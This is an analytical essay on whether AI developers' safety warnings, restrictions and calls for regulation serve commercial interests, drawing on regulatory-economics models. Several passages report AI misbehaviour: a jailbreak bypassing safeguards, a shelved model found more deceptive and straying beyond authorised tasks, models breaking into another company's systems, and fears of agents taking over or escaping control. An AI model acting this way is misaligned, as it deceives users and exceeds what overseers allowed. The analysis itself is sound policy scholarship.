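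The withdrawal is persuasive because the designers gave up work they had every reason to defend. Anthropic's warning about the model's abilities was therefore largely true, but that doesn't settle whether restricting access was the right remedy. Delay helps if defenders use the time to repair flaws, and Project Glasswing's partners did repair many. Small hospitals and volunteers who maintained important programs had to depend on those partners if they weren't invited to take part themselves.

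### The government takes control

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of the most advanced models, lasting up to 30 days. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of two versions of Anthropic's next model. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Claude Mythos 5 was for organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and had some of those safeguards lifted.

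On 12 June the government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

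Android Authority and others reported that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found the jailbreak. Anthropic maintained that it revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article by a supporter of AI oversight, objected that the government had bypassed its own ten-day-old framework.

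O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that on 26 June OpenAI also came under restrictions. At the administration's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers, and the government had to approve each one. OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's threshold for dangerous capability, though it admitted some uncertainty. It accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but did not want it to become "the long-term default". The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline until 1 July.

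Sacks blamed Anthropic for the government's alarm. He said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", though he conceded there was "some truth" in the warning. Officials probably reacted to Anthropic's claims. But if the claims were partly true, the company was right to make them, and the government was responsible for choosing a sensible response.

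By July the government's role had grown. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for their security programmes' partner lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, had already complained that appointees were choosing customers company by company without any law or process.

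### Why resist a restriction you asked for?

Anthropic restricted one model as too dangerous, then fought the government's restriction of the next. Critics found this suspicious because a company that cared only about the danger might have welcomed the second restriction.

Anthropic could still have objected if its safety concerns were sincere. It had restricted Mythos Preview because the model lacked adequate safeguards, and it believed Fable 5 had them. It said its own staff, the British institute, the American government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. It also said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". A company that cared only about sales would have made the same objections, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's sincerity.

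If exclusivity were profitable in itself, both companies would have had reason to welcome the summer's restrictions, which brought worldwide publicity and official confirmation that their models were powerful. Instead, they pressed to end them within weeks. This suggests that, by June at least, each company expected to gain more from selling its new model widely than from a reputation for danger. Anthropic may have had less computing power to spare in April, so this doesn't rule out a commercial motive for restricting Mythos Preview.

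The companies also lost the power to choose their customers and launch dates. That would bother a company equally whether it wanted to protect its business or thought officials were making bad decisions.

Anthropic's complaint about evidence also applies to its own conduct. In April it asked the public to accept a restriction that no outsider could appeal, and many of the flaws it cited were still secret because nobody had fixed them. But it also published a 244-page account of the model and let a government institute test it. That was far more evidence than the government gave Anthropic in June.

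### Stratechery's argument

Three days after the June order, Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argued that Anthropic's safety arguments can be both sincere and good for its business. Ben Thompson wrote that Anthropic needs to escape a market where rivals quickly copy each model and sell something similar for less. It can do so by dealing directly with users instead of supplying other software companies, and by collecting data on how people use its products. He expects Anthropic to do both and to explain each step as a safety measure. He thinks the explanations work because the company believes them. In his view, Anthropic is convinced that it takes the danger more seriously than anyone else does, so it can justify decisions that also happen to be profitable, which he calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world".

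His best example is a safeguard in Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed at launch that it would make Fable less effective for customers using it to develop advanced language models, without telling them when it did so. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company said it worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. After criticism, it decided to pass such requests to an older model and tell the user.

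The original plan served Anthropic's business directly, and customers could not have seen when it was affecting them. But Thompson goes too far in concluding from it that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build advanced models. The company said it was worried about developers with weaker safeguards, and it could hold that view while accepting careful competitors.

Thompson's other example, the rule that Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, is more mixed evidence. Anthropic said it needed the data to study jailbreaks and would not train on it. Thompson noted that the company had no safeguard, such as storing the data with a third party, to stop it from changing its mind. But the rule annoyed corporate customers and may have slowed Anthropic's growth. Thompson also predicted that Anthropic would eventually train on the data and restrict its API, citing safety for both.

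The strongest reply is that Anthropic has made too many expensive choices for them all to be a coincidence. Amodei argued this in October to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety, in an exchange that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's examples included delaying Mythos, imposing strict biological safeguards, refusing the Pentagon's terms and not selling to companies based in China. He accepted that a critic could suggest a hidden motive for each. An online post from June, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, adds that Anthropic's loud warnings had attracted the government's attention, which hurt the company.

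Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial and doesn't think Anthropic's choices were schemes, but he believes other considerations forced several of those choices, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Amodei was also writing shortly before his company sold shares, when its reputation was especially valuable.

Amodei's list disproves the claim that Anthropic's safety policies always favour its business. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that Anthropic accepts profitable safety policies too quickly because it sincerely believes it is careful. People scrutinise a sacrifice closely before making it, but they may scrutinise a profitable safety measure less. The secret safeguard in Fable 5 fits that pattern, since Anthropic dropped the secrecy only after outsiders objected. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), Ben Thompson extended the argument to other leading developers.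 He thought their calls to slow AI development might be sincere and still strategically useful to them.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful contrast because the company did not say it was too powerful to sell. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, confirmed the shortfall. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

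OpenAI lost at least a few weeks of sales of a new model. The loss was probably modest for a company of its size, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But it gained little in return, since no select group of customers was paying extra for GPT-6.1 Astra and a report that a model deceives people is bad publicity.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want software that misleads them or exceeds its instructions. Safety and quality control overlap in this case, as they do when a carmaker delays a car with faulty brakes. The decision is still good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch.

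Outsiders could check very little of this, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and kept the model. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. That suggests a model did not have to improve on its predecessor to pass. Only OpenAI could show how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell below that level. It could do so by publishing the shelved model's scores, which would not help anyone misuse a model they cannot run.

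### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 the two rivals disclosed, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

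The companies gave up, at least for now, the scientific credit for publishing a major result. They also brought their own move to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, which will take money and effort. In exchange, they told the public that their unreleased models could do something remarkable, two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading and while OpenAI was considering a listing of its own.

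Unlike most such announcements, this one had some outside support. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency considered the discovery new and valid, and confirmed that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency had no model to sell, although it had learned of the findings from the American government. Three days before the British agency's statement, America's National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards. It seems unlikely that both agencies were taking part in a sales campaign.

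Anthropic's handling of HAWK also makes the safety explanation more plausible. In July it published an attack on a scheme nobody used, and in December it withheld attacks on algorithms that people depend on. It could have published both if it wanted only attention, and it would have had reason to keep both secret if it wanted only to guard its research. The computer-security custom of reporting flaws privately fits this case much better than it fitted GPT-2, because network operators can replace a weak algorithm.

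The two companies did not announce plans to stop looking for such weaknesses. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies said they had limited access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. They have therefore withheld the results from everyone else while remaining able to produce more. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories.

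Cryptographers outside the companies and governments cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. When the methods come out, they will be able to check whether the attacks work, and any exaggeration in the December statement would be obvious.

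## Who gains when AI companies ask to be regulated?

A developer that holds back its own model loses sales while its rivals keep selling. A law can restrict its rivals too, so a company can sensibly ask for a rule it would never follow alone, and may even profit from it. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American developers endorsed slower AI development within hours of one another, and by December several were asking for binding limits. Critics called this self-serving. Economists have studied that suspicion for more than fifty years and distinguish several ways a company can gain from regulation.

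### How a company can profit from a rule

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often by keeping new competitors out. They can do this because the gains go to a few companies and the costs are spread across everyone else. Suppose a rule brings five companies $20 million each and costs 100 million customers $2 each. The customers lose twice as much as the companies gain, but each company has reason to spend millions on lobbying, and hardly any customer would take the time to oppose the rule to save $2. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this argument to AI, where technology changes quickly, officials know less than the companies do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

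This is regulatory capture, an idea that later researchers broadened. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Their definition includes rules that are too weak, but not good rules that happen to make a company richer.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes another way to gain from regulation. A company can benefit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts competitors more and the company recovers the extra costs through higher prices or new customers. For example, large, mechanised American coal mines could bear an industry-wide wage increase that was much harder on smaller, more labour-intensive mines. This can happen without anyone corrupting a regulator, and the rule may be a good one.

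Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described political alliances between groups with different motives in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support it. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, applied the comparison to AI in a 2023 essay. The comparison fits Anthropic awkwardly because the same executives could have both moral and commercial motives.

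| Idea | Who gains | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | The industry, or its leading firms | Industry influence led to a policy that harms the public |
| Raising rivals' costs | A firm that the rule burdens less than its competitors | The firm gains more from their difficulties than the rule costs it |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | The commercial allies of a moral campaign | Both groups want the same rule for different reasons |

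Critics often call all of these "regulatory capture", but a safety rule that is expensive only for careless companies would both raise rivals' costs and help the public.

### What a revenue threshold changes

Suppose a safety law costs every developer, whatever its size, $10 million a year for auditors, lawyers and paperwork, and each developer's profit before this cost is 10% of its revenue.

| Developer's revenue | Profit without the law | Profit if the law covers everyone | Profit if the law starts at $500 million |
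|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3 million | −$7 million | $3 million |
| $490 million | $49 million | $39 million | $49 million |
| $510 million | $51 million | $41 million | $41 million |
| $20 billion | $2,000 million | $1,990 million | $1,990 million |

If the law covers everyone, it costs the smallest developer a third of its revenue and would probably close it. The largest developer loses only 0.05% of its revenue, but that is still $10 million. If half of the closed company's business moves to the largest developer, the largest developer gains $15 million in revenue but, at the same 10% margin, only $1.5 million in profit. It would need to take that much business from seven such competitors to recover the $10 million.

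With a revenue threshold of $500 million, the smallest developer pays nothing and stays in business, so the largest one doesn't gain its customers. The threshold also penalizes growing companies. A developer just below it makes almost $50 million in profit, but after crossing it needs $600 million in revenue to make that much again.

A threshold protects small companies, but one large company can still use a rule against another. A developer that already pays for outside audits would pay nothing extra if the law required them, while a rival of the same size that doesn't would have to pay the full $10 million. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law to force competitors "to be operating at that level".

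### Who pays under the new state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks explaining how they will manage the worst risks, and they must report serious incidents. California gives them 15 days to report. New York gives them 72 hours and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

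SB 53 applies only to developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with less than $500 million in revenue must publish information about their models and report serious incidents, but they don't need a full framework. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small subsidiary of a large group can't qualify for these lighter duties on its own revenue alone.

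The companies that pay most are therefore large ones such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it is hard to see either law as a barrier to start-ups. The cost of training is already a much higher barrier. Adding $10 million to a $1 billion training run raises its cost by 1%. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" at that scale.

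A company's revenue is a better measure of whether it can afford to comply with a law than of how dangerous it is. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could train a very capable model under the lighter rules for small companies. Exempting small companies from the stricter rules may be fair, but it reduces safety.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act forbids publishing a model's weights, and both exempt small companies whether or not they publish theirs. Many open-weight developers start from a model that a much larger company trained. If a law made that company stop publishing its weights, these developers would lose free access to new models to build on, even if they were exempt themselves. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem too light to have that effect, since a safety framework costs about the same to write for an open model as for a closed one.

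Stronger rules could affect open weights more. Nobody can recall published weights, so lawmakers who wanted the power to stop a model after release would have to either exempt open-weight models or restrict their publication in advance. A developer that sells access through an API, as Anthropic does, would gain from that restriction.

### The calls of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger ones. Many employees at these companies own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so their request has some credibility, although signing with a thousand colleagues carries little personal risk.

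In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. He also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable AI agents that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet.

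Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside every leading developer, with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. The chief executives who backed Amodei included Altman at OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), however, described a president and Congress in no hurry to act.

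In November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and pace the most advanced development more generally. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the main figure as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help develop the next. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. He rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

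At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to prove that their safety measures worked before building more capable systems.

American antitrust law makes a voluntary agreement difficult because competitors generally may not agree to produce less. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption to address this.

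An antitrust exemption deserves more suspicion than a safety standard because it can let companies decide together how hard to compete, while a standard holds them to a limit that someone else has set. Rivals meeting to discuss safety could also agree on launch dates or prices. That risk would be smaller if officials attended the meetings and the exemption covered only named safety measures.

### Why a company may want a rule but refuse to go first

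Amodei wants every leading developer to slow down, but Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company won't do so alone. A sincere company could have good reasons for this position, even though it looks hypocritical.

Suppose two equally strong developers compete for $20 billion in profit. They split it evenly if both race or both slow down. If only one races, it gets $16 billion and the other gets $4 billion. Each company also puts a dollar figure on the danger to itself and everyone it cares about, which is $8 billion if both race, $5 billion if only one does, and $1 billion if neither does. The table shows one company's profit minus that figure, in billions of dollars.

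| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 2 | 11 |
| Company slows down | −1 | 9 |

Each company is better off racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2. If a law made both slow down, each would get 9. A company in this position can sincerely want the law and still refuse to slow down without it.

Now suppose the company privately thinks there is no danger, but would save $2 billion on training by slowing down. It gets $10 billion if it and its rival both race, $12 billion if both slow down, and $6 billion if it slows down alone. This company also wants the law and won't slow down first, so its behaviour doesn't reveal what it believes about the danger.

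A law can also preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April. If both must wait 90 days before using those models to build the next, the leader starts on 1 April and the rival on 30 June, so the gap remains three months. If only the leader has to wait, both start on 1 April and the leader loses its advantage. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

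That sentence is candid, and it makes the proposal more practical, since companies are more likely to accept a rule that doesn't ruin them. A slowdown could also hurt Anthropic, which needs fast growth to pay for the computing it has ordered. But Amodei also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips to China, which hold back Chinese competitors that an American limit on the pace of AI development wouldn't cover.

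*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives some theoretical support for rules that bind everyone. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The government sets a minimum level of safety for one or both, and then the general-purpose company decides how safe and capable to make its system. If a weak rule covers only the specialist, the final product can become less safe than it would be with no rule. Suitable standards for both companies act as a commitment and can improve both safety and performance. The model supports Amodei's plan only loosely because it describes a supplier and its customer, not two rivals in a race. It does count against proposals that regulate how businesses use AI but exempt the original developers.

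### Critics with interests of their own

Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, AIAIAI.FYI reports. In October 2025, he had similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suited it. Sacks invests in technology, and investors in AI start-ups usually prefer fewer rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, told The Guardian in 2023 that debating existential risk distracted policymakers from more immediate harms. Cohere sells AI to businesses and would gain little from a debate about the most powerful models.

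Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because companies often make them when they would benefit from weaker rules themselves.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, has no AI model to sell. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published in *Tech Policy Press*, he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also pointed out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei had used as a model for embedded evaluators, have influence because the government can punish banks.

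Karpf's point about punishment was good in September, when Anthropic was offering only to let evaluators in voluntarily. Amodei's November plan partly addresses it, since it would create binding law and a government power to block models. The share sale is weaker evidence of insincerity, because Amodei has always argued that a careful company needs to be at the front to influence the others, and that takes money, though the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to grow.

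Others focused on competition. Trent (2026) argued in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" worked as a "moat", a barrier that protects an established business. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want to block new competitors. Amodei can fairly answer this version of the charge with his record, since Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks lawmakers to spare smaller companies away from the frontier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also considers technology companies "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

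It is more plausible that Anthropic would gain an advantage over large rivals. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. A law would oblige OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to match practices that Anthropic has already partly adopted. This would raise rivals' costs, but Amodei has also openly described his strategy as setting a careful example and getting others to follow. The proposed limit of 60 to 90 days would still be at least four times as long as Anthropic's own.

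### What companies ask for in private

Public essays commit a company to little, so its lobbying can be a better guide to what it wants. The best-known mismatch between the two is OpenAI's early work on the European Union's AI Act. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The next month *TIME* revealed that OpenAI had sent European officials a paper in 2022 arguing that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The draft law imposed heavy duties on high-risk systems. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites OpenAI's paper as a recent example of possible regulatory capture.

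OpenAI's point was defensible, since the danger of a general-purpose model depends partly on how people use it. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman spoke to the Senate, so it may have changed its mind. The paper still favoured OpenAI by leaving more responsibility with its customers.

Anthropic faced a similar embarrassment in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill the company had been showing members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers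 could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. To stop a model, officials would have to persuade a federal court, and the draft would require the court to consider the harm to the developer but not the harm of leaving the model available. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

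Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reported that in June Anthropic told Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. The company presumably thought its own leaked draft bill was rigorous enough. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill contained policies the company had advocated openly since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected. Its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

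The draft would have made harsh rules harder to impose on anybody, so it does not fit the theory that Anthropic wants such rules to crush its competitors. It better fits the broader definition of capture, in which companies seek weak rules. Anthropic also had a less cynical reason to want limits on official power, because the government had shut off its models in June without explaining why. But courts could have protected it from arbitrary orders under a less one-sided test. The draft was not a sham, since Hashim credits it with good provisions on security and automated AI research. Still, the draft was much more protective of Anthropic than the essay Amodei published a month later.

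The companies differ more clearly in their political spending. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million that opposes state AI laws and favours a single, lighter national framework. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman donated personally, but his donations are difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's requests for strict limits. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

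Anthropic's $20 million donation matches its public statements, which counts in its favour. But it was a small sacrifice, since Anthropic takes in that much in under three hours at its third-quarter revenue, and a company trying to raise its rivals' costs could have made the same donation. Still, most industry money has gone to opposing regulation. In 2024 Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* counted about thirty lobbyists for Meta, which opposed regulation. Large parts of the industry also fought SB 1047 that year, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, although the Californian bill covered only the largest developers and a narrow class of models.

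### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and think tanks, and most were American. The researchers approached nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. Two of the researchers independently sorted the transcripts by the kinds of influence the experts described.

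| Way of influencing policy | Interviews mentioning it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| The prestige of technology companies and their staff | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Interviewees in only three sessions discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and most did not think companies had already captured American policy. The study also found that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. The later leak of Anthropic's draft supports this finding.

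The interviews are nearly three years old, and one of the arguments in them is out of date. An expert thought AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, but Anthropic, for one, now has a very large business to protect. The sample is also small, and the interviews record what well-informed people suspected, not what companies did.

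In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) analysed company statements, policy submissions and laws to examine how companies can use safety work to avoid binding rules. Their main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Developers present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level, but describe the science as too young to support detailed laws. Responding to SB 1047 in 2024, Amodei argued that the "nascency" of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary system look more respectable, which makes it easier to delay legislation.

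Companies can also use open weights to argue against regulation. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, citing its importance to innovation, and the final law contains a broad exemption. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety measures are useless or that companies adopt them in bad faith. They show how a company could use its safety work against regulation, but their examples can't establish how often lawmakers would have acted differently without that work. The argument that tests were immature was also partly true in 2024, and Amodei's request for mandatory testing in 2026 suggests that he no longer considers it decisive.

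In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 examples. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common, which again suggests that companies resist rules more than they ask for them. However, news coverage favours conflict, so the count doesn't measure how common these tactics are.

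American agencies often invite written comments before they make a rule or issue guidance, and companies might use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested this directly. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 requests for comment about AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared comments of the same length.

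Businesses cited less evidence than any other type of organisation. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses relied heavily on websites and cited few research articles or laws. Universities cited their own research more often than businesses did. However, 64% of the businesses' own research had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

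The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. It also reports that businesses supply little evidence while calling for "evidence-based" policy. The study counts citations and doesn't measure whether officials changed anything in response. A company that can meet a senator privately or hand over a draft bill has less need to persuade officials through public comments.

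## How can outsiders test whether a safety argument serves commercial interest?

A legislator who cannot test a model has to decide how much to believe the company that made it. If the company warns that the model is dangerous, the warning should count for less the more often the company would give the same warning about a safe model.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. If D means that the model is dangerous, S that it is safe and W that the developer warns, then:

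P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(W given D) × P(D) + P(W given S) × P(S)]

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 are dangerous. The developer warns about 90% of the dangerous ones, which makes 18 true warnings. Because warnings are profitable, it also warns about 60% of the safe ones, which makes 48 false warnings. Only 18 of its 66 warnings are true, so a warning raises a legislator's estimate that a model is dangerous from 20% to 27%. If the developer warned about only 10% of the safe models, 18 of its 26 warnings would be true, and the estimate would rise to 69%.

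| Share of safe models the developer warns about | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

If a developer warns equally often about safe and dangerous models, a legislator who saw a 20% chance that a model was dangerous has no reason to change that estimate after a warning. A commercial interest therefore makes a warning weaker evidence but does not refute it. A critic who concludes that a model is safe because its maker profits from calling it dangerous is mistaken, unless the maker is somehow more likely to warn about safe models than dangerous ones.

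The same arithmetic applies when several companies agree, as the four biggest developers did in September 2026. If each had the 60% false-warning rate and they erred independently, four warnings would raise the estimate to 56%. But companies that would all profit from the same rule are likely to raise the same false alarm. If they always warn together, four warnings provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate stays at 27%.

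Nobody knows any developer's false-warning rate. OpenAI overstated the risk of GPT-2 and Anthropic was largely right about Mythos Preview, but a few cases spread across different companies aren't enough to establish a rate for either. Without one, people tend to rely on their existing opinion of the company.

### What a biased speaker can still convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from a biased expert who can make statements without penalty and whose statements the listener cannot check. Economists now call such statements cheap talk.

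In their standard case, applied here to AI, a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and sends the legislator a message. The legislator then chooses how strict to make a rule, also between 0 and 1, and wants the strictness to match the danger. The developer wants a rule stricter by an amount b, its bias, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wanted.

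With a bias of 0.1, the developer can't credibly report the exact danger. If the legislator believed every report, a developer whose model had a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. The legislator would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and the legislator could no longer infer the danger from a precise figure.

Vaguer messages can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, the developer can truthfully report "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The legislator responds with a rule of 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Below 0.3 it prefers the result of saying "low", and above 0.3 the result of saying "high", so it has no reason to lie. But the legislator learns only which of the two ranges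 the danger is in.

A developer with bias b can send N distinguishable messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Three messages therefore require a bias below about 0.083, and two require a bias below 0.25. At 0.25 or more, the developer can't convey any information, even when it is telling the truth.

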